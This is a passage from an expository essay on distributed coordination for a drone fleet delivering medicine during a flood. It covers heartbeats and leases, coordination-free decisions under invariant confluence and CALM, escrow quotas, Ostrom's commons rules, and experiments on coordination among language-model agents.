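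One remedy is to make heartbeats depend on useful work. MAVLink warns developers against sending them from a separate part of a program that doesn't monitor the rest. MAVSDK's *Heartbeat Watchdog*, an optional tool for drone software, requires the application to keep showing that it is healthy. *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025) describes AI servers whose main processes answer heartbeats only from the loop that does their work, so the answers stop if that loop hangs. However, heartbeats can't detect stalls in some data transfers that run outside the loop.

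In older designs, a leader with a broken disk could keep renewing its lease without getting anything done. In Davis and colleagues' design, the lease is the leader's latest entry in a shared log. An entry counts only after most of the computers have stored it, so a leader that can't complete new entries soon loses its lease.

Each drone can also time the gap between a request and a usable answer. Permissions can carry an expiry time, so that a drone ignores permission to use the corridor at 10.05 if it arrives at 10.09. After several answers in a row that arrive too late to use, the drone should treat contact as lost, even if every heartbeat has arrived. These measurements would quickly reveal a backlog like Waymo's in San Francisco.

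A drone that repeats its request when an answer is late adds to the overload. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) gives the example of a service that normally handles 300 requests a second. When it slows down, its users repeat their requests, which raises the load to 560 a second, half of them repeats. The service may then be unable to recover even after the original problem is gone.

Something similar happened to leases during the AWS outage. A management system held a lease on each physical server and needed the failed database to renew it. The leases gradually expired over more than two and a half hours, although virtual machines already running on the servers were unaffected. When the database came back, the management system had so many leases to restore that its attempts timed out, and each failure added another attempt to the queue. Engineers had to limit incoming work and restart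 parts of the system, and restoring all the leases took about three hours. A drone fleet could reduce this risk by having each drone wait longer after every failed request, with different waits for different drones.

False alarms then caused further trouble. A system that checked the health of network equipment began using new servers before their network settings had arrived, so it sometimes marked working equipment as failed. It removed that equipment from service and restored it after the next successful check, and this extra work slowed down the checks. The connection errors stopped after engineers turned off automatic removal. AWS plans to limit how much capacity a load balancer, which spreads traffic across servers, can remove this way.

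### A captured coordinator

A coordinator captured by an attacker can still send heartbeats on time and renew every lease. A test that looks only for missing answers can also overlook accidental faults. AWS had designed its customer-support site to bypass an account system if that system failed to respond. During an outage, the account system returned invalid answers instead, and the site locked out legitimate users.

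Authentication can stop an outsider from forging the coordinator's orders. Each order carries a code that only someone with the coordinator's secret key can produce, and a serial number that lets agents reject a genuine order if someone records it and sends it again. But an intruder who controls the coordinator can use its key, so even harmful orders will have valid codes.

The drones then have to examine the orders themselves. If the operator has set a maximum delivery for each address, a drone can reject an order to take all 60 doses to one place. Drones can detect other harmful orders only by comparing them. For example, two drones may each receive a normal-looking permission to enter the corridor at 10.05.

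In *MeshHeal*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested mutual checking in a network of language-model agents without a central coordinator. They simulated failure by changing the models behind some agents, which still replied but did worse work. Neighbours with the relevant skills scored each contribution, and a low score sent it to two reviewers who could correct it. Agents whose scores stayed low stopped receiving normal work but got occasional test tasks so that they could return if they recovered. While some agents were failing, the network answered 83.9% of questions correctly, compared with 80.7% for the best competing method, and it processed less than half as much text.

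These agents made honest mistakes in work that their neighbours could judge, but an intruder can choose orders that look reasonable, such as a schedule that always sends medicine to one clinic last. Strict checks can also block a legitimate order. If the flood forced all the patients into one hospital, sending all 60 doses there would be correct.

The operator could instead run several copies of the coordinator and require them to agree. Protocols for this can withstand any behaviour from fewer than a third of the machines, but Huang and colleagues thought there were more efficient ways to deal with most gray failures. Copies that run the same software may also share a security hole, so an intruder who takes over one might be able to take over the rest.

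### Deliberate loss of contact

An attacker can also exploit the drones' fallback rules without touching the coordinator. Jamming fills a radio link with noise, so heartbeats stop arriving, just as they would if the mast had failed. Spoofing sends false signals that a receiver accepts as genuine, such as a notice that the coordinator has shut down. An attacker can use either to force a drone out of its normal mode at a chosen time.

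Authentication protects against a false notice, but not against messages failing to arrive. Several independent links make jamming harder because the attacker has to block all of them, but the links must not share a weak point. Two mobile networks that use the same mast would both fail if it flooded, whereas a satellite link might survive.

Spoofing may also interfere with leases if a drone sets its clock by navigation satellites. A false signal that set the clock back 30 seconds could make the drone keep a delivery after the coordinator had reassigned it. Kleppmann criticises a widely copied locking method for relying on a clock that can jump like this. Drones should measure their leases with an internal timer that outside signals cannot reset.

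Any set of links can be jammed, so losing contact should not give a drone new powers. If losing contact allowed each zone to promise doses without approval, an attacker with a jammer could cause all three zones to promise the same medicine. Zone A's standing authority to rearrange its own clinic visits does not create this risk, because A has it whether or not the link works.

Even a fallback that only restricts a drone can help an attacker. According to PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration*, when several failsafes trigger at once, the drone takes the most severe action, which may mean landing instead of returning home. This is a sensible precaution against accidents, but an attacker who caused the faults might be waiting where the drone lands. The ban on new powers also limits the drones when the coordinator really has failed, so the powers they already have must cover every decision that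 can't wait.

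## Which decisions are safe without coordination

If losing contact gives a drone no new powers, its operator must decide in advance which decisions it may make alone at any time. The obvious candidates are coordination-free decisions, which cannot break an invariant no matter what permitted decisions other agents make at the same time. Database researchers have an exact test for these decisions because they face a similar problem. A large database keeps copies of the same records on many servers. If every server must consult the others before changing anything, work is slow and may stop during a network failure.

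### Invariant confluence

Bailis, Fekete and colleagues (2014) call the test invariant confluence in *Coordination Avoidance in Database Systems*. In the test, two servers start with the same valid records and then lose contact. Each makes changes, checking every time that its own records still satisfy the invariant, and the two later merge their records. The permitted changes pass if the merged records also always satisfy the invariant, however many changes each server made. The common starting point excludes pairs of records that could never arise in practice.

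In the drone fleet, each zone plays the part of a server, and the records are a list of promised doses. Suppose all three zones last agreed that the fleet had promised 40 of its 60 doses. The links then fail, and zones A and B carry on:

- Zone A promises 12 more doses, so its list adds up to 52.
- Zone B promises 15 more doses, so its list adds up to 55.
- The merged list contains the original 40, A's 12 and B's 15, which add up to 67.

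Promising doses fails the test because merging two valid lists produced an invalid one. Smaller promises would not help, because if 59 doses are already promised, one more from each zone makes 61. Even with 20 doses free, A can't safely promise any, because B and C may already have promised all 20.

A careless merge can hide the problem. If the zones kept only a running total and replaced the older figure with the latest, they would end up with 55, and nothing would look wrong until the depot ran out. Bailis and colleagues describe the same fault in bank accounts, where two simultaneous withdrawals can leave a balance that reflects only one of them.

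Whether a change passes the test depends on the invariant as well as the change. If the only rule is the limit of 60, separate zones can safely cancel promises, since every cancellation lowers the total. But if at least one clinic must always have a delivery on the way, cancelling fails the test, because A and B could each cancel one of the last two deliveries and leave none.

A small change in how a task is worded can also determine whether it needs coordination. If two servers can each give a new employee the number 5, two employees may end up with the same number, but each server can safely pick any unused number from its own range. The zones could label their promises the same way, with A using A1, A2 and so on, so that no two promises share a label when the lists are merged.

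### Why no cleverer software can get round the test

Bailis and colleagues prove that a system can meet all of these conditions if, and only if, the permitted changes have invariant confluence:

1. Every server's records satisfy the invariant at all times.
2. A server carries out each change it receives, unless the change cancels itself or would break the invariant in that server's own records.
3. Servers that can exchange messages eventually hold the same records.
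4. No change has to wait for another server.

A decision that passes the test is safe to make without coordination, because each zone checks its decisions against its own list and the test guarantees that the lists will merge safely later.

Passing is also necessary. Suppose that two valid lists merge into an invalid one, and that while the link is down, A makes the decisions that lead to one list and B makes those that lead to the other. Neither zone has information about the other's decisions, and neither has broken the invariant in its own records, so the second condition requires both to go ahead. When the link returns, the third condition requires them to merge, and the result is invalid. This is true however the software works, so any system must then give up one of the four conditions.

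Drones that have lost contact can't consult the other zones, so they have three options left: promise too much medicine, keep separate lists that are never reconciled, or turn clinics away. Separate lists would be useless because the medicine still comes from one depot. Only turning clinics away keeps the drones from promising more than the limit.

Bailis and colleagues applied the test to TPC-C, a standard benchmark that imitates a wholesale supplier's ordering system, and ten of its twelve rules passed. The other two failed because they require order numbers to run in sequence. The researchers gave each order a temporary number, did the rest of the work without coordination between servers, then assigned the real number on a single server as the last step. Their prototype handled 12.7 million new orders a second on 200 servers, about 25 times the best earlier result. A drone could likewise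 record a clinic's request and plan a route alone, and need permission only to make the promise.

### Monotonic problems and the CALM theorem

A related test concerns a program's conclusions instead of its invariants. *Keeping CALM* (Hellerstein, 2019) calls a program monotonic if new information can add to its conclusions but never forces it to withdraw one. Formally, a program P is monotonic if P(S) ⊆ P(T) for all sets of facts S ⊆ T. The CALM theorem, short for "consistency as logical monotonicity", states that a problem has a consistent, coordination-free solution if and only if it is monotonic. "Consistent" here means the result doesn't depend on the order in which messages arrive.

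Two database tasks show the difference. The first is detecting deadlocks, in which programs wait for one another in a loop and none can proceed. A server that finds such a loop can report it immediately, because further messages may reveal more loops but will not undo this one. The second task, clearing unused objects from memory, is harder. A server may delete an object only if nothing on any machine refers to it. It has to hear from every other machine first, because the next message could reveal a reference.

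Once the drones know that zone B has promised ten doses to clinic 4, nothing they learn later will change the fact that B made that promise. But before a drone promises the last ten doses, it has to be sure that nobody else has promised them, and the next message could show that somebody has.

One half of the proof is simple. If conclusions only accumulate, machines that eventually receive the same facts will reach the same conclusions. The other half has to rule out every possible scheme for avoiding coordination, so it must distinguish coordination from ordinary data delivery. The proof by Ameloot and colleagues, which Hellerstein summarises, does this by considering every way of spreading the data across the machines, including putting all of it on one. A program that has to send messages even then is coordinating. A program that clears out memory would have to send messages, because the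 machine with all the data can't know that it has everything until the others confirm that they have nothing.

*A Preliminary Model of Coordination-free Consistency* (Li and Lee, 2025) gives another proof that applies beyond databases. Its definition requires a coordination-free system to stay consistent while the network is split, as it is when a fleet loses contact.

The original theorem covers database queries with one right answer, but many fleet decisions have several. If two drones are waiting for the corridor, either may go first. *Complete CALM* (Hellerstein, 2026) extends the theorem to such problems by listing every permitted output for each possible input. A problem can be solved without coordination if, whatever permitted outputs different machines have already given, some later permitted output builds on all of them. The corridor decision fails this test because "drone 1, then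 drone 2" and "drone 2, then drone 1" are both permitted, but no schedule can include both. Two drones that choose separately may therefore choose incompatible orders.

Hellerstein also explains that coordination has to produce a commitment, which is an irrevocable decision that rules out results that were still possible. Suppose three people are voting for one of two candidates. Once two of them have chosen the same candidate, an official can announce the winner, since the third ballot can't change the result. But if the first two votes are split, an official who makes "no winner" the final result has to refuse the third ballot, and that refusal is a commitment. Systems also make commitments when they put simultaneous events in order or choose between competing candidates.

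Machines can make conflicting commitments only if more than one of them is allowed to make the same choice. If each choice has a single owner, the owner can make it without consulting anyone, even while the network is split. Hellerstein proves that invariant confluence, the database test, is a special case of the 2026 theorem, so the two agree wherever both apply.

### The drones' decisions

The table applies these tests to the fleet, assuming that the operator has changed nothing else about how the drones share their work.

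| Decision | What could go wrong | Safe without the coordinator? |
|---|---|---|
| Logging a sighting | Nothing, because the logs can be combined | Yes |
| Finishing an assigned delivery | Two drones serve the same order | Yes, while the drone's assignment lasts |
| Swapping clinics within zone A | Two drones go to one clinic and none to another | Yes, if the drones involved can reach one another |
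| Promising a dose | The fleet promises more than 60 | No |
| Entering the corridor | Two drones are inside at once | No, unless the drone already holds that turn |

Logging is safe as long as the drones record what they saw rather than what they inferred. Suppose one drone reports water on a road at 10.05 and another reports the same road dry at 10.20. Both reports belong in the merged log. If the first drone had recorded "this road is impassable", later information could have made its entry wrong.

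A delivery that the coordinator assigned before losing contact already has a single owner, but under the leases described earlier, ownership lasts only 60 seconds without a renewal. An operator who wants drones to finish their deliveries during a long outage would need leases that cover the whole flight, and the coordinator would then have to wait longer to replace a crashed drone. A drone that has not yet collected its medicine also needs a turn in the corridor, so only the part of the delivery from the depot to the clinic is safe without coordination.

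Swapping clinics requires coordination only between the drones in the swap. If the four drones in zone A can still communicate with one another, they can act as a single owner of the zone's clinic visits, an example of nested authority. If a hill then blocks communication between two pairs of these drones, each pair can still swap its own clinics but not the other pair's.

A drone cannot reliably judge from its own camera whether it is safe to enter the corridor. Drones at opposite ends could both see that it is empty and enter together, even though each followed a sensible rule and its information was correct a moment earlier.

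### How much ordinary work needs coordination

The fleet is an invented example, so it can't show how common the unsafe decisions are. *When Coordination Is Avoidable* (Ju, 2026) applies the CALM test to ordinary business tasks, starting from organisation theorist James Thompson's 1967 classification of work. In pooled work, people contribute separately to a common result, as when each zone maps its own flooded roads. In sequential work, one person's output becomes the next person's input. In reciprocal work, people depend on one another in both directions.

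Ju proves that pooled work is monotonic. Sequential work is too, if each handover arrives in the right order and new input only adds to what later workers produce. Whether reciprocal work is monotonic depends on the feedback. A report stays monotonic if a reviewer only appends comments, but not if the reviewer can reject earlier parts. The proof assumes that tasks have deterministic results, that messages arrive reliably and that everyone's information eventually agrees.

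Ju then classified 65 team workflows from a widely used catalogue of business processes. Forty-eight were monotonic, including nine whose steps had to happen in order. The other 17 all involved dividing a finite shared resource, such as a budget, staff or production capacity. Two of these, assigning technicians to jobs and scheduling work on shared production lines, closely resemble the drones' problems.

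This pattern partly follows from the method. The first question on Ju's checklist is whether the parts of a task draw on a shared pool, and any task whose parts do so counts as needing coordination. But later questions, such as whether one person's output could make another's wrong, could have identified other tasks that need it. None of the 65 workflows failed on those questions alone, which is some evidence that shared resources are the main difficulty.

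Ju also used a language model to classify 13,417 tasks from O\*NET, a US database of occupations. The model labeled 5,564 (41.5%) as monotonic, and the share ranged from 32% in management to 52% in the sciences. These labels are less reliable than those for the workflows, because O\*NET describes what one worker does and the model had to classify each task as if a team shared it. When Ju checked the model against the 65 workflows, its only mistakes were marking safe work as needing coordination, so the true share of monotonic tasks may be somewhat higher than 41.5%.

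The failing workflows pose the kind of problem that Elinor Ostrom studied, although Ju does not draw the connection. A fish that one boat catches is no longer available to another, and the same is true of a budget, a dose or a minute in the corridor. Ostrom's communities coordinated their use of such resources beforehand, by agreeing on rules about who could take how much. Her work is therefore relevant to sharing doses and corridor time, but drones can log sightings without such rules. Her farmers could also make up for a bad week by taking less water the next, whereas the drones may have only one flood to respond to and one stock of medicine.

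### What happens when agents don't coordinate

To illustrate the theory, Ju gave ten tasks to teams of three to five language-model agents. The models were GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all from 2025, and each team tried each task ten times. In one version, another model planned the work, passed on intermediate results and settled conflicts. In the other, each agent received only its own part of the task, plus the previous agent's output if the parts had to be done in order, and a program combined the answers.

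Four tasks involved a shared limit. In one, five departments requested staff, and the total could not exceed 25 positions. Without coordination, the teams broke the limit in all 120 attempts at these tasks. They succeeded in 90% to 100% of attempts at the four pooled tasks. They always succeeded at one of the two sequential tasks, but the two Claude models succeeded in only 60% and 70% of attempts at the other.

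The score of 0% mainly reflects the agents' lack of information and is weak evidence about their abilities. An agent that sees only its own department cannot know how much the others will request, so even a more capable model would have to guess. The experiment also used binary scores, so a team that exceeded its limit by one position received the same failing score as one that doubled it.

Coordination solved most of these failures, but the coordinated teams processed 2.3 to 4.4 times as much text. Ju uses these figures to estimate how much a business could save. Suppose a fraction f of its tasks needs coordination and coordinated work costs c times as much as uncoordinated work. If it coordinates everything, it could avoid this share of its spending:

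(1 − f)(c − 1) ÷ c

With 17 of 65 workflows failing, the share is between 42% and 57%. This is an upper limit because few businesses coordinate every task equally. A fleet may benefit more from sending its coordinator fewer requests, which could prevent a backlog like Waymo's in San Francisco.

Agents can sometimes share a resource without talking if they already have a suitable rule. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tested this with a classic puzzle in which five agents sit in a ring with one fork between each pair. Each agent needs the forks on both sides to eat. If all five pick up the fork on their left at once, they all wait for a second fork and none can eat.

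Five language models from several companies reached this kind of deadlock in 25% to 90% of runs when they acted simultaneously and without messages. Agents that acted at random did so in 13%. The worst model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had no deadlocks in 20 runs after the researchers gave it a rule that odd-numbered agents take the left fork first and even-numbered agents take the right. With 20 runs, the true rate under the rule could still be as high as 16%. Three rounds of messages before each move worked as well as the rule, but a single round hardly helped.

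The rule is more useful than the messages to a fleet that has lost contact, because it needs no link. However, the corridor is riskier than the puzzle, because nothing would prevent two drones from entering it at once. In the puzzle, if two agents reached for the same fork, the simulation gave it to the one with the lower number, so they could get stuck but could never both hold it.

### What the test takes for granted

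Whether a decision is safe without coordination depends on how people divide the task. Ju reclassified ten of the workflows under different but reasonable assumptions, and three labels changed. Investment planning became safe when each division had its own budget instead of drawing on a shared pool. Assigning technicians became safe when the company first divided them by region. A product review, however, began to need coordination once reviewers could reject earlier specifications. If every borderline workflow counted as needing coordination, the monotonic share would fall from 74% to 60%.

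For the drones, this means promising doses is unsafe only while every zone draws on the same stock. The operator could instead give each zone a quota of doses that it may promise without asking.

The test also protects only the invariants that somebody has written down. Bailis and colleagues warn that a system can pass it and still give wrong results if the list is incomplete. Ju considers failures on tasks with hidden constraints the most dangerous. Suppose one clinic needs insulin and only one drone in zone A has a cooled box. A swap that sends another drone to that clinic would pass the test unless the operator had written a rule about keeping insulin cold. Invariants must also hold in the air, not just in the records. A drone that drifts off course may enter the corridor without any log recording it.

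Ju suggests treating doubtful tasks as needing coordination, because wrongly labelling a task "safe" can produce wrong results, while wrongly labelling it "unsafe" mainly adds overhead. This is sensible when a coordinator is available, but during an outage a drone will not make a delivery that was wrongly labelled "unsafe", and a clinic may go without medicine. The operator therefore has reason to examine doubtful tasks before an outage instead of forbidding them all.

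The test still largely works when messages are unreliable. If a drone crashes before sending its sightings, the others know less than they could have, but any monotonic conclusions they have already drawn remain true. Lost messages disrupt handovers more, because a drone that needs another's photographs of a landing site can't plan its approach without them.

Language-model agents pose a more serious problem because they may respond differently to the same information. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) lists three ways these agents violate the assumptions of older theories. Their outputs are partly random, their messages have no guaranteed format, and the meaning of a message can shift as agents pass it on. "Up to ten doses if we have them" might become "ten doses" after two retellings, even though no agent made an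 obvious mistake.

Hellerstein's extended theorem can accommodate some of this randomness. If two routes are both safe, an agent can pick either. But the theorem does not protect against an output that the designers never permitted, such as a promise based on a wrong sum. For future work, Ju proposes pairing a language model with a formal verifier. On a drone, the model could suggest a promise while ordinary software added up the doses and blocked any promise that would exceed the limit.

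Finally, the test treats every broken invariant alike, but some are much easier to repair than others. If the fleet promises 67 doses, the operator can apologise, look for medicine elsewhere or reduce some deliveries, though a clinic may already have relied on the promise. If two drones meet in the corridor, they will collide before anyone can merge their records. A drone without a current turn must therefore stay out of the corridor even when its battery is low, which is safe only if it can land elsewhere.

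## Dividing shared resources before contact is lost

The operator can give each zone a quota of 20 of the 60 doses before the flood, so that promises pass the test devised by Bailis and colleagues. A promise in zone A then can't use up medicine reserved for zone B. Database engineers have used quotas like these, called "escrow", since the 1980s.

### Escrow

*The Escrow Transactional Method* (O'Neil, 1986) describes an order clerk whose customer asks what ten gross of widgets would cost. While the clerk works out the discounts and delivery charges, someone else may buy the widgets. Databases could prevent this by locking the stock record, but then every other clerk had to wait to use it until the customer decided. O'Neil's method sets aside the ten gross and leaves the rest of the stock available.

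The database grants a request only if it can fill it whether earlier reservations are confirmed or cancelled. Suppose two drones have reserved 12 and 15 of the 60 doses and may still cancel. If both confirm, 33 doses remain, and if both cancel, 60 remain. The database checks every new request against the lower figure, so it refuses a third drone that asks for 40. Each drone can confirm or cancel later, in any order, without the total exceeding 60 doses.

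O'Neil compares this to a company doing business on several continents. An escrow officer moves the money for one deal out of the general account and into a separate one. If a hurricane cuts off a site, that sum is stuck, but the company can still use the rest of its money.

A drone that has lost contact can't ask a central database to set anything aside, so the operator has to do it beforehand and in bulk. Suppose the flood cuts the three zones off from the coordinator and from one another, and each has a quota of 20. If zone *i* has a quota of *q* and its clinics ask for *d* doses, it promises the smaller of the two numbers. The total then can't exceed the sum of the quotas, whatever the clinics ask for:

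min(d₁, q₁) + min(d₂, q₂) + min(d₃, q₃) ≤ q₁ + q₂ + q₃ = 60

| Doses requested in A, B and C | Total requested | Promised without quotas | Promised with quotas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30, 25 and 20 | 75 | 75 | 60 |
| 30, 15 and 10 | 55 | 55 | 45 |

In the first case, the quotas prevent 15 promises that the depot could not have met. In the second, the depot has enough for everyone, but zone A turns down requests for ten doses while B has five to spare and C has ten. This shortfall is the drawback of guarding against overpromising. Without quotas, the drones would have served every clinic in the second case, but only by luck, because no zone could have checked whether the total was 55 or 75.

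The same problem can arise inside a zone. The four drones in zone A can share their 20 doses while they can reach one another. If the operator expects them to lose contact with one another too, it can give each drone five doses, but then no drone can commit eight doses to one clinic. Dividing the supply into smaller shares lets the drones keep working through more kinds of partition but wastes more medicine.

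### Moving shares between zones

Zones that can still reach one another don't have to accept the original split. Balegas, Serra and colleagues (2015), in *Extending Eventually Consistent Cloud Databases for Enforcing Numeric Invariants*, designed a "bounded counter" that lets data centres trade shares without a central server. In their example, a counter starts at 40 and must not fall below 10, so there are 30 rights to subtract one. Three data centres might get ten rights each. A data centre can spend its rights or transfer them, and it works out its balance like this:

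rights left = rights created here + rights received − rights given away − rights spent

Only the data centre itself records what it has used or given away, so those two figures are always up to date. Its records may not yet include a transfer from elsewhere. Its calculated balance can therefore be too low but never too high.

A data centre that is running short asks a better-supplied one for half the difference between them, and the giver never hands over more than half of what it has. If data centre A had 2 doses left and data centre B had 14, A would ask for 6 and both would end up with 8. B subtracts the 6 before A adds them, so the two can't both promise the same doses, although a lost message would leave those doses unusable for a while. A might repeat its request if the first answer is slow. To keep B from sending the doses twice, each request states how many doses A has recorded from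 B so far, and B ignores the request if it has already sent more than that.

Balegas and colleagues tested the design on Amazon data centres on both American coasts and in Europe, with a counter that allowed 6,000 subtractions. With ordinary counters, programs checked that the value was positive before subtracting, but together they still exceeded the limit, and the excess grew with the number of users. The bounded counter never exceeded it. Most operations were fast because the data centres transferred spare subtractions to one another in the background. Delays occurred when a data centre ran out and had to request more, which happened more often as the supply shrank. A fleet would likewise need its links most when the medicine was nearly gone.

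During a partition, each side can use the rights it holds but can't transfer any to the other side. If only C is cut off, A can still use B's five spare doses in the second case, which raises the total from 45 to 50.

Zones can enforce some other rules by dividing up the actions each rule permits. If four deliveries are under way and at least one must continue, the zones can divide three cancellations among themselves. *Conflict-free Replicated Data Types* (2018), an overview of data structures that merge safely, extends this approach to rules that cover several counters, but leaves open which other rules the approach could enforce.

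### Silent zones and outdated quotas

When zone A stops answering, the coordinator risks allocating the same doses twice if it gives zone A's unused doses to B and C. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives an example of this problem with a budget shared by AI agents. A user authorises two payments, and a coordinating agent assigns one each to worker A and worker B. Worker B makes its payment. Worker A sends its own, but the reply is lost, so the coordinating agent assumes that worker A has failed and reassigns its payment to worker B. Worker B makes that payment too, and then worker A's original payment goes through. Each step looked reasonable, but the agents made three payments when the user had authorised only two.

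Even with a longer timeout, the coordinating agent couldn't tell a payment that never happened from one whose confirmation is late. Zhu and Wang's protocol therefore keeps an uncertain payment charged to the budget until there is proof that it succeeded, or that it didn't happen and no longer can. Without such proof, the system can write the money off but never reuse it. Zhu and Wang also prove that an unowned unit of budget can't safely be available on both sides of a partition, so any budget the agents may spend during a partition must have an owner beforehand. They checked the protocol on small models and by crashing test programs at awkward moments. These checks are good evidence that the logic works, but they don't show how much money a real business would leave stuck.

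An expiry date on zone A's quota wouldn't free the doses either. It would stop A from making new promises, but the coordinator still wouldn't know how many A had already made. Until A reports back, the coordinator has to count all 20 doses as promised.

A change to quotas can also fail partway through. Suppose the coordinator cuts A's quota to 10 and raises C's to 30, but the link to A fails before the message arrives. A still has 20, B has 20 and C has 30, for a total of 70. The coordinator should wait for A to confirm the cut before it tells C about the increase. If a link fails between these two steps, ten doses go unused.

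Quotas can become outdated when the stock shrinks. If a refrigerator fails at the depot and ruins 20 doses, the zones may still promise 60 when only 40 are usable. The operator can keep a reserve against this, but if the coordinator holds it, the zones can't use it once the coordinator fails. With 15 doses in reserve and quotas of 15 each, the zones in the second case would promise only 40 of the 55 doses requested.

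It would be better for the hatch at the depot to control the reserve and release spare doses to any drone that arrived there. The hatch would then be the reserve's single owner and would need no link to the outside. However, a drone would have to make the trip, and use a turn in the corridor, without knowing whether any doses were left.

### How large each share should be

Equal quotas are rarely best. Suppose records of past floods show that zone A needed a twenty-first dose in half of them, while zone C needed its twentieth in only one out of ten. Moving one dose from C to A would deliver 0.4 more doses on average (0.5 − 0.1). The operator should keep moving doses until the next one is about equally likely to be needed in every zone. Doses for patients who need the medicine more urgently should count for more in this calculation.

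The shortage caused by dividing the stock depends on how much the zones' needs differ at any one time. Suppose the clinics in each zone are equally likely to request 10, 20 or 30 doses, independently of the other zones. Quotas of 20 leave an average of 10 requested doses unmet. A working coordinator that could send any dose anywhere would still leave about 5.6 unmet, because total requests sometimes exceed the 60 doses in stock. Dividing the stock therefore leaves an average of about 4.4 more requested doses unmet per flood.

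If the flood always hits the three zones equally hard, they all run short together or all have doses to spare. Quotas and a coordinator then both leave an average of 10 needed doses unsupplied, so dividing the stock does not increase the shortage. Quotas increase it most when one zone is hit hard and the others are spared.

While the links are working, the coordinator can adjust each zone's quota every few minutes as requests come in. When contact fails, the zones have shares based on flood conditions from the previous few minutes instead of last year's average.

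### Dividing time in the corridor

The operator can divide the corridor's time in much the same way. Suppose a drone takes one minute to fly through. A timetable could give each of the twelve drones a two-minute slot, repeating every 24 minutes. If a drone enters only during the first 40 seconds of its slot, it is out within 100 seconds of the slot's start, which leaves at least 20 seconds before the next drone may enter.

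Those 20 seconds allow for clocks that disagree. If one drone's clock is slow and the next drone's is fast, the drones still won't meet as long as each clock is wrong by less than ten seconds. The leases described earlier didn't depend on clocks agreeing on the time of day, but a timetable does, so a false satellite signal that shifted one drone's clock could cause a collision.

The timetable allows 30 passages an hour. A coordinator that sent in each drone as soon as the last one was out could manage nearly twice as many. The timetable is even less efficient when demand is uneven. If only zone A needs the corridor, its four drones share ten passages an hour and the other 20 slots are lost, because unused slots, unlike spare doses, can't be saved for the next day.

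A right-of-way rule wastes less time than time slots because it fixes the order in which drones enter, not when they enter. For example, a drone leaving the depot could go before one arriving, and the lower-numbered of two arriving drones could go first. But the rule works only if the drones detect each other before entering, and a hill may prevent that. It is better suited to the open air outside the corridor, where drones have room to turn away. To enter the corridor, a drone should need both a current slot and a clear view, in case an earlier drone has broken down inside.

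### Fishing spots and irrigation turns

Fishers in the Turkish town of Alanya devised a timetable of this kind, which Elinor Ostrom describes in *Governing the Commons* (1990). Around 1970, about 100 fishers were competing for the best spots, sometimes violently. After more than a decade of trial and error, they settled on a yearly routine. Each September, they listed everyone entitled to fish and every usable spot, spacing the spots so that one net did not block fish from the next. They drew lots for their starting places. Each boat moved one spot east every day until January, and one spot west every day after that, because the fish had changed direction.

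SES Library's *Alanya Coastal Fishery* adds that the draw took place in a coffee house and that some fishers drew blanks. In 1983 there were 37 boats for 34 spots. A crew that drew a blank could rest, mend its nets or fish with lines until the rotation gave it a place.

Kaivanto (2018), in *Community-level natural resource management institutions*, explains why drawing lots helped even though it added no fish. Suppose a good spot is worth 8 and a poor one 6, and two boats at the same spot split its value. If two fishers each pick a spot at random, independently and with the best odds for themselves, they average about 10.3 in total because they sometimes pick the same spot. If they toss a coin to decide who goes where, they earn 14. Neither gains by ignoring the coin, since even the fisher sent to the poor spot would get only 4 by moving to the good one. Game theorists call this a correlated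 equilibrium, in which everyone acts on the same random signal and following it is in each person's interest as long as the others do.

This fails when the good spot is worth more than twice as much as the poor one, as it was in fisheries like Alanya's. Half of a spot worth 14 is better than all of one worth 6, so a fisher would be tempted to intrude. Rotation reduced the temptation because every fisher would get a turn at the best spots. An intruder who stayed at a good spot would also offend a different neighbour every day.

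Checking took almost no effort, because a crew whose turn it was at a good spot would arrive early and defend it, and the others would take its side to protect their own turns. The few offences were easy to settle in the coffee house. According to Kaivanto, the system had ended by about 2005 because tourism had displaced the fishing, not because people stopped obeying the rules.

Spanish irrigators had to divide water that they mostly couldn't store. In Valencia, farmers took water in a fixed order and each used as much as the crops needed, so a farmer could be fairly sure of getting enough but not of when. In Murcia and Orihuela, where water was scarcer, the rules also limited how long each farmer's gate could stay open. Alicante, which had a large reservoir, held a water auction every Sunday. The drones' resources also differ in whether they can be stored. Doses keep, so zones can trade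 them, but drones have to take turns using the corridors. Time limits are safer for drones than a fixed order, because a drone that waits for the one before it to finish will wait forever if that one has crashed.

Irrigators, like the fishers, could check one another without extra work. The next farmer in line waited beside the gate, so the farmer finishing a turn couldn't easily run late, and the next one couldn't start early. This wasn't enough during a severe drought in the Japanese village of Shiwa, where one broken dike could do great harm, so all the adult men patrolled together every night and watched one another.

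A drone waiting for its slot can similarly see whether the corridor is still occupied. But it has no crop to lose, so the operator has to program it to check and report what it finds. The operator also has more reason to worry about faults than about cheating. Twelve copies of one program may all make the same mistake, and then none will notice it in the others, whereas a hundred fishers are unlikely to misread the list in the same way on the same morning.

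A broken quota is also harder to notice than a boat in the wrong place. If zone A promises 25 doses, the other zones can't detect it until the depot runs short. The hatch could count what each zone collects and refuse A's twenty-first dose, but by then a clinic would already be expecting it. Zhu and Wang put the check earlier. Separate software reserves the money, and a gateway verifies the reservation before the payment goes out.

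### When copies of one model choose alike

Identical agents might be able to do without a timetable, since each can predict the others' choices by considering what it would do itself. People do something similar when they choose an option that stands out, which the economist Thomas Schelling called a focal point. For example, two friends who lose each other in a city may both go to the main station. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that different options may stand out to language models and to people, which would matter if a rescue pilot and a drone had to guess each other's route.

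*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 language models in single-round games. Copies of the same model played together without exchanging messages, and the researchers told each copy that the others were the same model. A score of 1 meant the best possible joint result, −1 the worst, and 0 matched a standard prediction for players who choose independently. The two strongest models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, did well in almost every two-player game. Many of the smaller models did well when both copies had to pick the same action, but several scored below −0.5 when the copies had to pick different ones.

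Sinishaw and colleagues suggest that two copies with the same information and reasoning tend to make the same choice because they have nothing to break the tie. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) similarly concludes that what makes language models good at matching one another also makes them fragile where variety is useful. In teams of two or three agents choosing among three actions, nearly all the smaller models scored below zero in most games. The researchers left the two strongest models out of the team games because of cost, so the results don't show whether those models would have done better.

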